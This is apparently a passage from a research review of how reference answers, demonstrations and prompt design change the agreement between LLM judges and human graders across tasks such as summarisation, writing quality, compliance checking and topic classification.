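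The opening date in the third pool summary is true, so a judge without the article has no reason to object to it. A judge with the article could still pass the date because it recognises it as true, which would be correct when grading accuracy but not consistency. The balanced accuracy figures don't separate this mistake from others, since the unsupported claims can include both true and false ones. The prompt at least needs to tell the judge that a true statement fails if the article doesn't support it.

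A reference summary is a poor replacement for the source. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 0.552 when the judge had a correct reference summary but no article, against 0.565 when it had neither. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) that the article alone had brought. This is probably because a short summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge that compares against it may mark correct extra details as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

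With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole source. When the source was placed among ten irrelevant documents, error detection fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Another language model decided whether the errors the judge reported matched those that people had marked, so these figures are less certain than those for labelled claims. The drop suggests that demonstrations might make a judge worse at checking consistency, because each one adds its own source article to the prompt. However, the irrelevant documents weren't marked as belonging to other items, and clear labels might prevent the drop.

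### What a missing reference costs

Krumdick and colleagues studied questions with one right answer. Two other studies removed or added a reference for tasks where many different texts could be good.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better response in pairs from five datasets labeled with human preferences. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the reference answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The judges matched the human choice 73.7% of the time with the paper's reference-free prompt and 79.1% with RefEval, its prompt that includes a reference. Agreement between the judges was 76.6% without references and 81.4% with them.

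The rise in agreement between judges is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy. If all the judges choose whichever response looks more like the same reference, they will agree with each other more often even when the reference is bad, but that alone doesn't make them agree more often with people.

Besides adding a reference, the RefEval prompt gives detailed instructions for using it, such as checking facts against it and marking down material that goes beyond it. With two older prompts that give less guidance, adding a GPT-4o reference raised accuracy by only about two points, from 72.3% to 74.0% and from 72.5% to 74.8%. With the first of these, a reference written by the judge itself worked nearly as well, reaching 73.3%. So a good part of the 5.4-point gain seems to depend on telling the judge how to use the reference.

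Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, found a much larger effect. Their benchmark tests models on four writing tasks in Chinese and English, and the references are mostly professional texts. To check their GPT-5.2 judge, they took 50 instructions from each task and had trained experts rate models' responses from 1 to 5. They then paired responses and measured how often the judge's scores put the two in the same order as the experts' scores. They repeated the test after removing one part of the judge's prompt at a time:

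| Writing task | Full prompt | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Edit a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Write from a short brief | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Without a reference, the judge's agreement with the experts on the last task was close to the 50% expected from random choices. On that task it had little else to compare the text with, while the prompts for the other tasks also supplied surrounding text, an outline or a draft. Every figure is an even percentage, which suggests 50 pairs per task. With so few pairs the individual figures are rough, but a fall of 36 points is far too large to be noise.

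This comparison may still overstate how much a reference helps in general. The full prompt was presumably written for a judge with a reference, and deleting part of it is a harsher test than writing the best possible reference-free prompt. Shi and colleagues wrote a separate reference-free prompt and found a much smaller gap, but they also used different judges and tasks, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

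The results from *RAVEL* seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that a reference made judging worse on news summaries, but the judges had different tasks. In the news test, the judge looked for factual errors, and the article already contained everything it needed. In the writing tests, the judge decided which of two texts was better, and a professionally written reference gave it a standard that the brief didn't. This suggests that a reference helps with open-ended work when it shows how good a text should be, but can mislead a judge that uses it as a list of permitted facts.

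### What demonstrations did in two early studies

If the judge mainly lacks a standard, demonstrations might provide one. Two papers from 2023 tried this on several criteria with GPT-3-era models. Their results are useful as history, but their prompts differ in important ways from those of a modern judge.

In GPTScore, the model never writes a grade. Instead, the method measures how probable the model finds the text that it is evaluating:

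$$\text{GPTScore}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S))$$

Here h is a text of m tokens, and T is a prompt built from a task description d, a definition of the criterion a and any accompanying text S, such as a source. The weights w are all equal. The idea is that a model instructed to write a good summary will assign a higher probability to a good summary than to a bad one. The samples in the prompt are completed pairs, such as an article followed by its summary, without grades, so they can show what a good text looks like but not how strictly people mark.

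Fu and colleagues compared prompts that had only an instruction with prompts that also had examples, using 19 models from four families. For the accuracy of Chinese-to-English translations, adding examples raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.278 to 0.297. The gain for fluency was larger, from 0.111 to 0.160. When they varied the number of examples for the GPT-3 models, accuracy hardly improved beyond four. The smaller models tended to get worse with a single example, which the researchers attributed to the one-sidedness of so few examples.

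With samples in the prompt, the average correlation for informativeness fell slightly on two sets of short descriptions written from structured data, from 0.406 to 0.403 and from 0.247 to 0.240. The correlation rose for the GPT-3 models on both sets, from 0.383 to 0.436 and from 0.251 to 0.315, but fell for the other three model families on both. Perhaps only the GPT-3 models could make use of the samples, but they also differed from the others in training and size. For consistency in summaries, the main results come from prompts without samples.

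It is also doubtful that these results are reference-free. The paper labels both the translation and data description set-ups as scoring from the source. But it explains them by saying that the source of a translation is in another language and that structured data is hard for the scoring method to handle, which would be reasons to avoid the source. It also treats translation as a paraphrasing task and leaves scoring across languages to future work. This suggests that the model was given an English reference, so the gain in accuracy may only mean that samples helped it compare two English sentences.

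Jain and colleagues used graded examples instead, giving a GPT-3 model up to four scored summaries from SummEval and asking it to write a score for another one. Four was the most that would fit, because the prompts for consistency contained whole news articles. With four examples, the Spearman correlations with human ratings were as follows:

| Criterion | Shown with each summary | Randomly chosen examples | Examples spread across the score range | Effect of going from one to four examples |
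|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Source article | 0.486 | 0.298 | No improvement |
| Relevance | Reference summary | 0.467 | 0.485 | Improvement |
| Coherence | Nothing | 0.476 | 0.497 | Improvement |
| Fluency | Nothing | 0.366 | 0.397 | No improvement |

The researchers varied the number of randomly chosen examples in a test on 200 summaries and described the improvement from adding more as slight. They also tried three different sets of four examples, and the correlation for a criterion could vary by about 0.07 between sets. The slight improvement could therefore partly reflect which examples were drawn. The test began at one example, so it doesn't measure the effect of going from no examples to one, when a judge would first learn the format and the scale.

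Relevance is the closest of the four criteria to informativeness, and the model scored it better with more examples. But the model had a reference summary for relevance, so this isn't evidence about a reference-free judge. It scored consistency without a reference, and more examples didn't help. Jain and colleagues suggest that extra examples had little to add because nearly all the summaries had near-perfect human scores for consistency. For this criterion, the choice of examples mattered far more than their number, as the drop from 0.486 to 0.298 shows. Coherence was the only criterion scored without a reference that improved with more examples, and judging it requires no outside facts.

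### Why a standard carries over and a fact does not

Suppose a judge's prompt includes a 300-word answer that restates the question, graded 1, and a two-sentence answer that gives the key figure, graded 5. Neither is related to the next item, but together they show that these graders reward the key figure rather than length. The judge can apply that standard to a new text because it concerns how a text relates to its task, and that relationship recurs from item to item.

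Now suppose the next item is the $3,000 answer about Abigail's lease. Ten correctly graded answers about share prices and sales tax don't contain the rule for low-value leases, and they would be the same if the rule were different and $3,000 were the right answer. A judge that doesn't know the rule would receive the same prompt in both situations and have no basis for giving different verdicts. Adding more examples of this kind doesn't change that.

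Demonstrations could still make such a judge look more accurate. If 30% of the answers to a set of hard questions are right, a zero-shot judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and passes them all agrees with the experts 30% of the time. If several demonstrations with failing grades then cause it to fail every answer, its agreement rises to 70%. Its kappa is 0 in both cases, because it gives right and wrong answers the same grade.

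Krumdick and colleagues tested something close to this situation by giving the judges a correct reference answer to a different question. On the questions that a judge had got wrong, kappa was 0.09 with the unrelated answer, 0.22 with no reference and 0.57 with the expert's reference for the right question. The margins of error are about 0.1, so the unrelated answer may not have reduced agreement, but it clearly didn't help. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt presented the unrelated answer as a reference for the question at hand, whereas a demonstration comes with its own question and a grade.

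Demonstrations might still improve accuracy in two ways. If an example involves the same rule, such as another low-value lease, it can supply the missing fact and work much like a partial reference. This is more likely when someone picks examples that resemble each new item. Demonstrations might also lead a judge to use knowledge it already has. Zheng and colleagues described maths errors in which GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the answers it was grading. Examples in which the grader works out the answer before reading the response might prevent such errors, but only on problems the judge can solve.

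For consistency, the source already supplies the facts, so demonstrations mostly need to teach the judge what standard to apply. A demonstration can give a low grade to a summary that includes a true detail its article doesn't mention. The judge then has an example of how to treat the pool's opening date, even though the demonstration is about a museum.

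## How the number of demonstrations changes agreement with people

Demonstrations usually change recent judges' average agreement with people only slightly, and most of the change comes from the first three to five. Agreement can still rise or fall a lot for individual judges. The early test by Zheng and colleagues with three demonstrations is of limited use here because it mainly measured whether GPT-4 kept its verdict when two answers swapped places. Newer experiments compare judges with human grades or labels and use zero to fifteen demonstrations.

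### Whether a judge can replace one human grader

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, made the broadest comparison of prompts with and without examples. They tested whether a judge could replace one human grader without lowering the panel's agreement, rather than how often it matched a majority vote. The judge therefore only has to do about as well as a typical panel member.

The test works by repeated sampling:

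1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and pick three human grades for each.
2. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one randomly chosen grade per item with the judge's grade and compute alpha again.
4. Repeat this 300 times and see how often the loss of agreement stays within a small margin.

In each round, the judge needs

$$R_{\text{mixed}} - R_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

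where the two R values are the alphas of the mixed and all-human panels. A judge passes if this holds in at least 95% of the rounds. The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by up to a tenth. On SummEval, people's alpha with each other is 0.60, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panels need an alpha above about 0.56. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's panels averaged 0.64, which is better than people alone. GPT-5.6 Terra's averaged 0.56, which was too close to the limit to pass.

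Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and only about 1% of those that were less accurate. The test can't detect errors that a judge shares with people, because shared errors look like agreement.

They then applied it to 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each dataset. Most judges can't take every kind of input, which left 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Every prompt included the task definition and the dataset's annotation guidelines, and the few-shot version added five randomly sampled examples. The paper doesn't list reference answers as part of the prompts. The judges passed in 75 combinations (37.3%) zero-shot and 71 (35.3%) with five examples. This difference is too small to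 show that examples generally do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that they generally help.

The total also combines opposite effects on different judges. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, up from 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17, down from 7. Most of the other judges passed on the same number of datasets or on one or two fewer.

A pass rate misses any change that doesn't cross the line. The next table averages the alphas of the mixed panels over the 11 judges that handled text, for six of the 12 text datasets:

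| Dataset | What people graded | People only | Zero-shot judge on the panel | Five-shot judge on the panel | Judges that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2 / 8 |
| MultiPref | Which response is better, and by how much | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2 / 8 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 9 / 1 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 8 / 1 |
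| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 11 / 0 |
| CEBaB | Star rating that fits a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4 / 4 |

Two of the three pairs of grades in a mixed panel involve the judge, so the judge's own agreement with people changed by about 1.5 times these figures. On the Loneliness data, five examples helped every judge, and the average gain was the largest in the table. People agreed with each other at 0.90, though, so no judge came close to passing and the pass rate did not change.

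Average agreement rose on six of the 12 text datasets, changed by less than 0.01 on three and fell on three. It fell on SummEval, MultiPref and a dataset of human ratings of prompt quality. All three involve rating how good a text is overall, and the first two are especially close to the tasks a judge is usually given. Most of the datasets with gains involve narrower judgments, such as whether a remark is ironic or abusive. Examples may be better at showing where a label starts to apply than at showing what makes a text good. Three datasets are too few to establish that, especially as a different random draw of examples could change the results.

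Omar and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets to test whether five was a good choice. In most cases, the test statistic changed little after three to five examples, and using more than five changed only four pass/fail results. Irony detection was more sensitive to the number of examples. On SOMOS, where people rated the quality of synthetic speech, two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen examples.

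The SOMOS result is weak evidence for long prompts because people barely agree with each other on that dataset (alpha is 0.05), which leaves little shared opinion for a judge to learn. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, even a judge that gave random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

In 47.3% of the combinations, a judge passed with at least one of the prompting methods tested, which also included step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several prompts. Some of that increase comes from choosing the best method after seeing the results. It still seems worth trying a prompt with and without examples on a sample that people have graded. The sample needn't be large, since judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100.

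### What seven examples buy, and what they cost

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how examples affect both accuracy and the amount of computation. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench, adding three, five or seven solved comparisons to the prompt. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

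They also tried alternatives to examples, each without any demonstrations. One was Qwen 3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it gives a verdict. Another was a rubric written for each part of the benchmark, and a third was a reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge, with accuracy in percent and compute as a multiple of the plain prompt's:

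| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| 7 examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
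| Reasoning mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Seven examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. The first three added 3.1 points, the next two added 1.1 and the last two added 0.3. Compute grew at a steady rate as examples were added, and the last two alone added more than twice the compute of the plain prompt. Reasoning mode raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used less than twice the compute of the plain prompt.

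The compute figures rise almost in proportion to the number of examples, so they seem to include processing the full prompt for every item. Processing a fixed set of examples once and reusing the result would narrow the compute gap, but it wouldn't make seven examples as accurate as reasoning mode.

Adding examples didn't always improve accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter judge was already accurate on the Chat questions, and every number of examples tested lowered its accuracy there, with three lowering it most. On the Reasoning questions, its accuracy was highest with three examples and slipped as more were added. The smallest judge became less accurate on Reasoning with every number of examples and on Chat with three. The middle-sized judge became slightly less accurate on Reasoning with three.

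Safety shows the opposite pattern. Seven examples beat reasoning mode at all three sizes, by 4 points for the largest judge, 8 for the middle one and 10 for the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues describe safety evaluation as following a specific policy. Reasoning can't reveal which policy the labellers had in mind, but examples can convey some of it. For the two larger judges, a written rubric conveyed it better and used far less compute, so anyone who can put the standard into words may not need examples. The rubric lowered the smallest judge's accuracy on Safety, while examples raised it from 47.8% to 58.0%, so examples may be easier for a very weak judge to use.

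The advantage of reasoning also doesn't hold for every kind of task. Omar and colleagues' judges passed in 35.3% of combinations when asked to reason step by step, the same share as with five examples. RewardBench includes many questions on which a judge can work out the better answer, while the datasets in *ALTRA-TEST* mostly require opinions and labels that reasoning can't settle.

### Small compliance judges and Persian literature

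Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, found more encouraging results for small judges that check whether a chatbot's response complies with regulations. There were five criteria, including data privacy and human oversight, with four yes/no questions for each. Dussert compared the judges' answers with an annotated set based on guidance from regulators and security bodies. The judges had no model response to compare with, and the few-shot prompt added five annotated examples per criterion:

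| Judge | Zero-shot agreement | Change with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.3% | -0.2 points |

Qwen's overall change is near zero because large gains and losses cancel out. Its agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection, where hidden instructions are meant to take over a model, and fell by 30 points on human oversight.

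These figures are rough. The few-shot results cover 44 cases and the zero-shot figures in the table cover 49, so the two conditions may not include exactly the same items. Each criterion has only about ten cases, and the four answers about a case are not independent. Allowing for this, Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at close to 30 points. Qwen's gain on prompt injection is larger than that margin, but its loss on human oversight is about equal to it.

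When Dussert rearranged the four questions in the prompt, Phi-4-mini's overall agreement fell by 11.2 points, more than it had gained from the examples. Its agreement on data privacy fell by 25 points. Three of the four judges gained five to twelve points from the examples, which is promising, but rearranging the prompt could plausibly erase some of those gains.

In pilot tests with several models, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found that adding examples with human ratings generally lowered the Spearman correlation between the judge and human raters of creative writing. Five people rated 200 short literary texts in Persian from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including originality, emotion and attractiveness, and the judges answered the same questionnaire. People had written half of the texts and GPT-3.5 the other half.

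GPT-4.1 did best with examples, so the researchers tested it further with only high-scoring examples, only low-scoring ones, or a mixture. The mixture worked best, but most of GPT-4.1's scores stayed the same as without examples, and in several cases they agreed with people less.

The evidence that examples reduce agreement comes mainly from the pilot tests, because the detailed few-shot results cover only GPT-4.1. With mixed examples, its scores correlated with people's at 0.50 for elaboration, which is how fully a text develops its idea, and 0.34 for originality. Seven zero-shot judges averaged 0.34 and 0.40 on these qualities. So GPT-4.1 with examples was not a poor judge by the standards of this task, but comparing it with other models doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

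Paraphrasing the question about fluency also changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores so much that they correlated at only 0.33 with its earlier ones. If a paraphrase can reorder the texts that much, a modest change after adding examples might come from almost any difference between the two prompts.

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) measured on a larger scale how much a prompt's effect varies between judges. They collected more than a million scores from four judges using nine prompting strategies in 27 languages. One strategy added examples of high and low quality. The judges applied a rubric without a separate reference, and most of the texts they graded were good ones written by people.

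The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy 1.2%. Their interaction, the extent to which a strategy's effect depends on the judge, explained 5.6%. In maths, the interaction explained 29.7% and strategy alone 3.6%. These figures cover all nine strategies together, and a change in scores need not change agreement with people. They are still consistent with the reversals that Omar and colleagues and Dussert found, and are a good reason not to copy the number of examples from a study that used a different judge.

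### Five models and five different curves

Most of these studies compared too few different example counts to show how agreement changes as examples are added. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models with zero, one, two, three, five and eight examples. The models classified 200 news articles into four topics, with one accepted topic per article. Because the task was classification rather than judging, the results can't show how well a judge would agree with people, but they show how differently models can respond to the same increase in examples.

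The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of each topic's articles that the model found with the share of its labels that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
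| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Gemini's agreement with people barely changes as examples are added, and GPT-4o-mini's rises slowly. With only 200 articles, chance could explain the difference between each model's best result and its zero-shot result. Llama 3.1 8B improves greatly with one example, holds steady up to five and collapses at eight. The other two Llama models do best with no examples. The 70-billion-parameter model's agreement drops sharply when examples are added, then partly recovers.

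Comparing results at only two numbers of examples can be misleading. Testing Llama 3.1 8B with only zero and eight examples would suggest that examples hardly matter, although a single example raised its score by 0.34. Testing Llama 3.3 70B with only zero and two would exaggerate the loss at five or eight.

The curves don't completely isolate the effect of the number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni used a fixed set of examples at each count, so a dip could come from the particular articles in the prompt. Three or fewer examples also can't cover all four topics, and a model may become less likely to choose a topic missing from the examples. That might explain part of Llama 3.3 70B's recovery at five examples.

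### When the judge already knows the task

Examples add nothing if a judge already applies the standard that people used. The CEBaB restaurant reviews come close to this case. Without examples, ten of the 11 text judges had panel alphas between 0.77 and 0.80, above the 0.72 for people alone, and adding five examples changed almost nothing for those ten. This is unsurprising, since a language model has probably read a huge number of star ratings.

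On the hate-speech data, examples helped the weaker judges but not the stronger ones. The average for the six smaller open models' panels rose from 0.30 to 0.41 with examples, while the five commercial judges' panels averaged 0.47 with or without them. The commercial models were already much closer to the human figure of 0.53, so they had less room to improve. In the news test, the two models whose scores changed least, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, also started with high scores.

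But the gain from examples seems to depend on the gap between the judge's standard and the graders', rather than on the judge's general ability. On the Loneliness data, agreement for the commercial judges' panels rose from 0.46 to 0.62, a bigger improvement than the smaller models made. Those judges were good at many tasks, but without examples they didn't use the five-level loneliness scale the way these graders did. Seven examples also helped the Qwen 3 judges about equally, adding 4.4 points for the small judge, 4.2 for the middle one and 4.5 for the large one, which counts against the idea that weaker models gain more.

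This explanation fits an early plateau well. If the graders are consistently stricter than the judge about one kind of flaw, two or three examples may be enough to show this, and a tenth would add little. The explanation doesn't account for why agreement sometimes falls, because if the judge knew the task and ignored the examples, adding more wouldn't change its agreement with the graders.

### When examples distract or anchor the judge

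When adding examples lowers agreement with people, there are two plausible causes. The longer prompt may distract the judge model from the item it has to grade, or the model may anchor on particular examples, giving too much weight to features or grades that happen to appear in them. If length is the problem, agreement should keep falling as more examples are added. Anchoring could lower agreement most when there are only a few examples, before others balance them.

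Anchoring better fits the drops in accuracy on Chat in the Qwen 3 study. Accuracy dropped by 3.1 points with three examples but by only 0.8 with seven, even though the prompt was more than twice as long. Llama 3.3 70B also did worst with two examples and better with five or eight. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples lead the model to reason about them, and that with more examples it goes back to giving a short answer. The results are consistent with this explanation, but their experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of which examples were chosen.

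Anchoring may also explain why Qwen 3 1.7B improved so much on prompt injection while losing 30 points on human oversight. Each criterion had its own examples, and Dussert suggests that the examples anchor context-sensitive models. But the sample is so small that chance could account for much of the loss.

There is also some evidence that longer prompts may distract judges. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, judges missed more errors when they were given irrelevant documents. If the SummEval examples included their articles, the same effect could have contributed to the lower agreement for eight of 11 judges. But the average accuracy of the Qwen 3 judges rose even though their examples were also long, with two full responses in each.

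The collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at eight examples looks most like a problem of length, and Dwivedi and Soni attribute it to the longer prompt being too much for the model to handle. Eight news items fill only a tiny part of the model's context window, so the prompt can't have exceeded it. Because the result comes from a single set of eight examples, something in that set may also have caused the failure.

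### When examples mainly repair the output format

If examples help mainly by getting the judge to answer in a format a script can read, the first example should bring most of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B's jump from 0.53 to 0.86 fits this prediction closely. One labelled article shows only one of the four topics, so it can hardly have taught the model to tell all four apart, but it could easily have shown the model how to format its answer.

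Llama 3.3 70B shows how much the reading of answers can distort a curve. With Dwivedi and Soni's first script, 19.5% of its zero-shot answers were unreadable, and the share rose to 76% with five examples. The measured F1 at five examples was 0.26. A better script cut the unreadable share to 2% and raised the score to 0.79:

| Examples | Unreadable, first script | F1, first script | F1, corrected script |
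|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

In this case, adding examples made the format worse. Dwivedi and Soni say the model had started explaining its choices in full sentences. They treat the losses that remain after the correction as real classification errors, but some may come from the script misreading answers. The corrected script takes the first topic word it finds, so an explanation that mentions "the world economy" before choosing Business would count as World.

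Their account of the first script is also puzzling. The version they print searches for a topic name anywhere in the answer, so it should have found "World" in the sentence they give as an example of a failure. The figures show that the choice of script mattered, but the reason is less clear than the paper suggests.

Gemma 3 4B gained the most from examples in Dussert's study, and better-formatted answers might explain part of that gain. The model's explanations often failed to support its scores, and it sometimes wrote free text when the program needed a yes/no value. Dussert suggests that examples reduced this incoherence, but doesn't separate the effect of better-formed answers from that of better judgement.

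For stronger judges, format is unlikely to be the main reason for the gains. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge gave the same kind of verdict in all four parts of RewardBench, so making its verdicts easier to read should have helped in all four. Instead, seven examples raised accuracy by 9.3 points on Chat Hard, 7.5 on Safety and 2.1 on Reasoning, and lowered it by 0.8 on Chat. The large gain on Safety, where the labels reflect a policy, fits better with the judge learning a standard.

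How a study treats unreadable answers also affects whether it can detect that examples helped a model follow the answer format. Dwivedi and Soni counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a model that learned the format gained accuracy. Mehrabi and colleagues excluded responses without a valid score, so a judge could have given valid scores much more often without any change in its average score.

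## How demonstrations shift the judge's use of the rating scale

Demonstrations can raise, lower or spread out a judge's scores without making the judge better at telling good texts from bad. Judges without a reference tend to use only part of the scale, which leaves plenty of room for such changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the judges separately scored a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, still gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

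Bunched scores produce ties. The next table compares the order of each pair's scores with the preferences of GPT-4, not of people:

| Judge | Scale | GPT-4's order | Tie | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 to 5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 to 10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
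| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale broke many ties, but this helps only if the judge can tell which response is better. The share of pairs that InternLM2.5 ranked in the same order as GPT-4 rose by 17 percentage points, and the share it ranked in the reverse order rose by 18, which is about what guessing would produce. For Llama 3, these shares rose by 11 and 4 points, so some of its ties had hidden real differences between responses.

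High scores may mean that most of the responses are good. A judge is too generous only if it gives higher scores than people give the same texts, and on one widely used dataset the judges gave lower scores than people did.

### Four examples and the missing 5s

The experts who graded the SummEval summaries gave a 5 for consistency 89% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that most of its zero-shot judges gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. When the prompt included four randomly chosen examples with human grades, the judges' scores shifted towards the experts' pattern. The researchers based the prompts on each dataset's annotation guidelines and do not describe using reference answers.

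Their main measure leaves out one human grader at a time. It then asks how often the judge's score is at least as close to the remaining graders' scores as the left-out person's score is. They call this the advantage probability. The next table gives it for SummEval, along with the Pearson correlation between the judge and people:

| Judge | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, four examples | Advantage probability, zero-shot | Advantage probability, four examples |
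|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Asking the same judges to reason step by step without examples gave advantage probabilities of only 0.46 to 0.67. This may be because the judges mainly lacked information about how these experts used the scale, which reasoning about a summary would not supply.

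A judge can get a high advantage probability by matching the graders' usual scores, even if it can't tell the summaries apart. For example, Mistral 7B's zero-shot scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, yet it had the highest zero-shot advantage probability of all six judges, 0.62 on the full dataset. This was due to its consistency ratings, where it gave 5s about as often as the experts did and reached an advantage probability of 0.87, against around 0.45 for the other judges. Much of the improvement with four examples could therefore come from judges giving more 5s.

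The correlations also rose, which adding a point to every score would not cause. A change in how the judge uses the scale could still raise them, because the SummEval figures pool ratings for four criteria, and people use the scale differently for each one. Suppose experts give two summaries a 5 and a 4 for consistency, and a 2 and a 1 for coherence. A zero-shot judge gives them a 3 and a 4 on both criteria. With examples, it gives a 4 and a 5 for consistency, and a 1 and a 2 for coherence. It still scores the worse summary higher on both criteria, but the correlation over all four ratings rises from -0.32 to 0.80 because its scores, like the experts', are now higher for consistency than for coherence.

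Results on the other datasets were less impressive. Across four judges and five datasets, the advantage probability rose with examples in 13 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two, although Calderon and colleagues report that examples improved nearly all the judges. On a set of chatbot replies to queer young people, GPT-4o's advantage probability fell from 0.82 to 0.75 with examples, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 0.74 to 0.83. On MT-Bench, which uses pairwise comparisons and so has no rating scale for examples to illustrate, the probability changed by at most 0.01 for any judge.

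The improvement on SummEval also didn't carry over to the newer judges that Omar and colleagues tested, most of which agreed less with people after seeing five examples. The judges, the examples and the measure were all different, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The newer judges' scores may already have been closer to the experts', leaving less room for improvement.

### Learning the level without learning the order

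Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, separated these two kinds of learning in a related rating task. Their models predicted how well a reading-comprehension question distinguishes stronger students from weaker ones, rather than grading texts. The true value for each question is the correlation, among real test-takers, between answering it correctly and scoring well on the whole test. The models received the passage, the question, the answer options and the correct answer.

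The 793 questions covered four levels of English proficiency, and the typical value differed by level, from 0.41 for the lowest to 0.24 for the highest. The researchers took the examples from the same level as the question being rated, but from other reading passages. They then computed the Spearman correlation in two ways, once over all questions and once comparing only questions at the same level:

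| Model | Examples | Correlation, all questions | Correlation within levels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0.261 | 0.013 | 0.138 |
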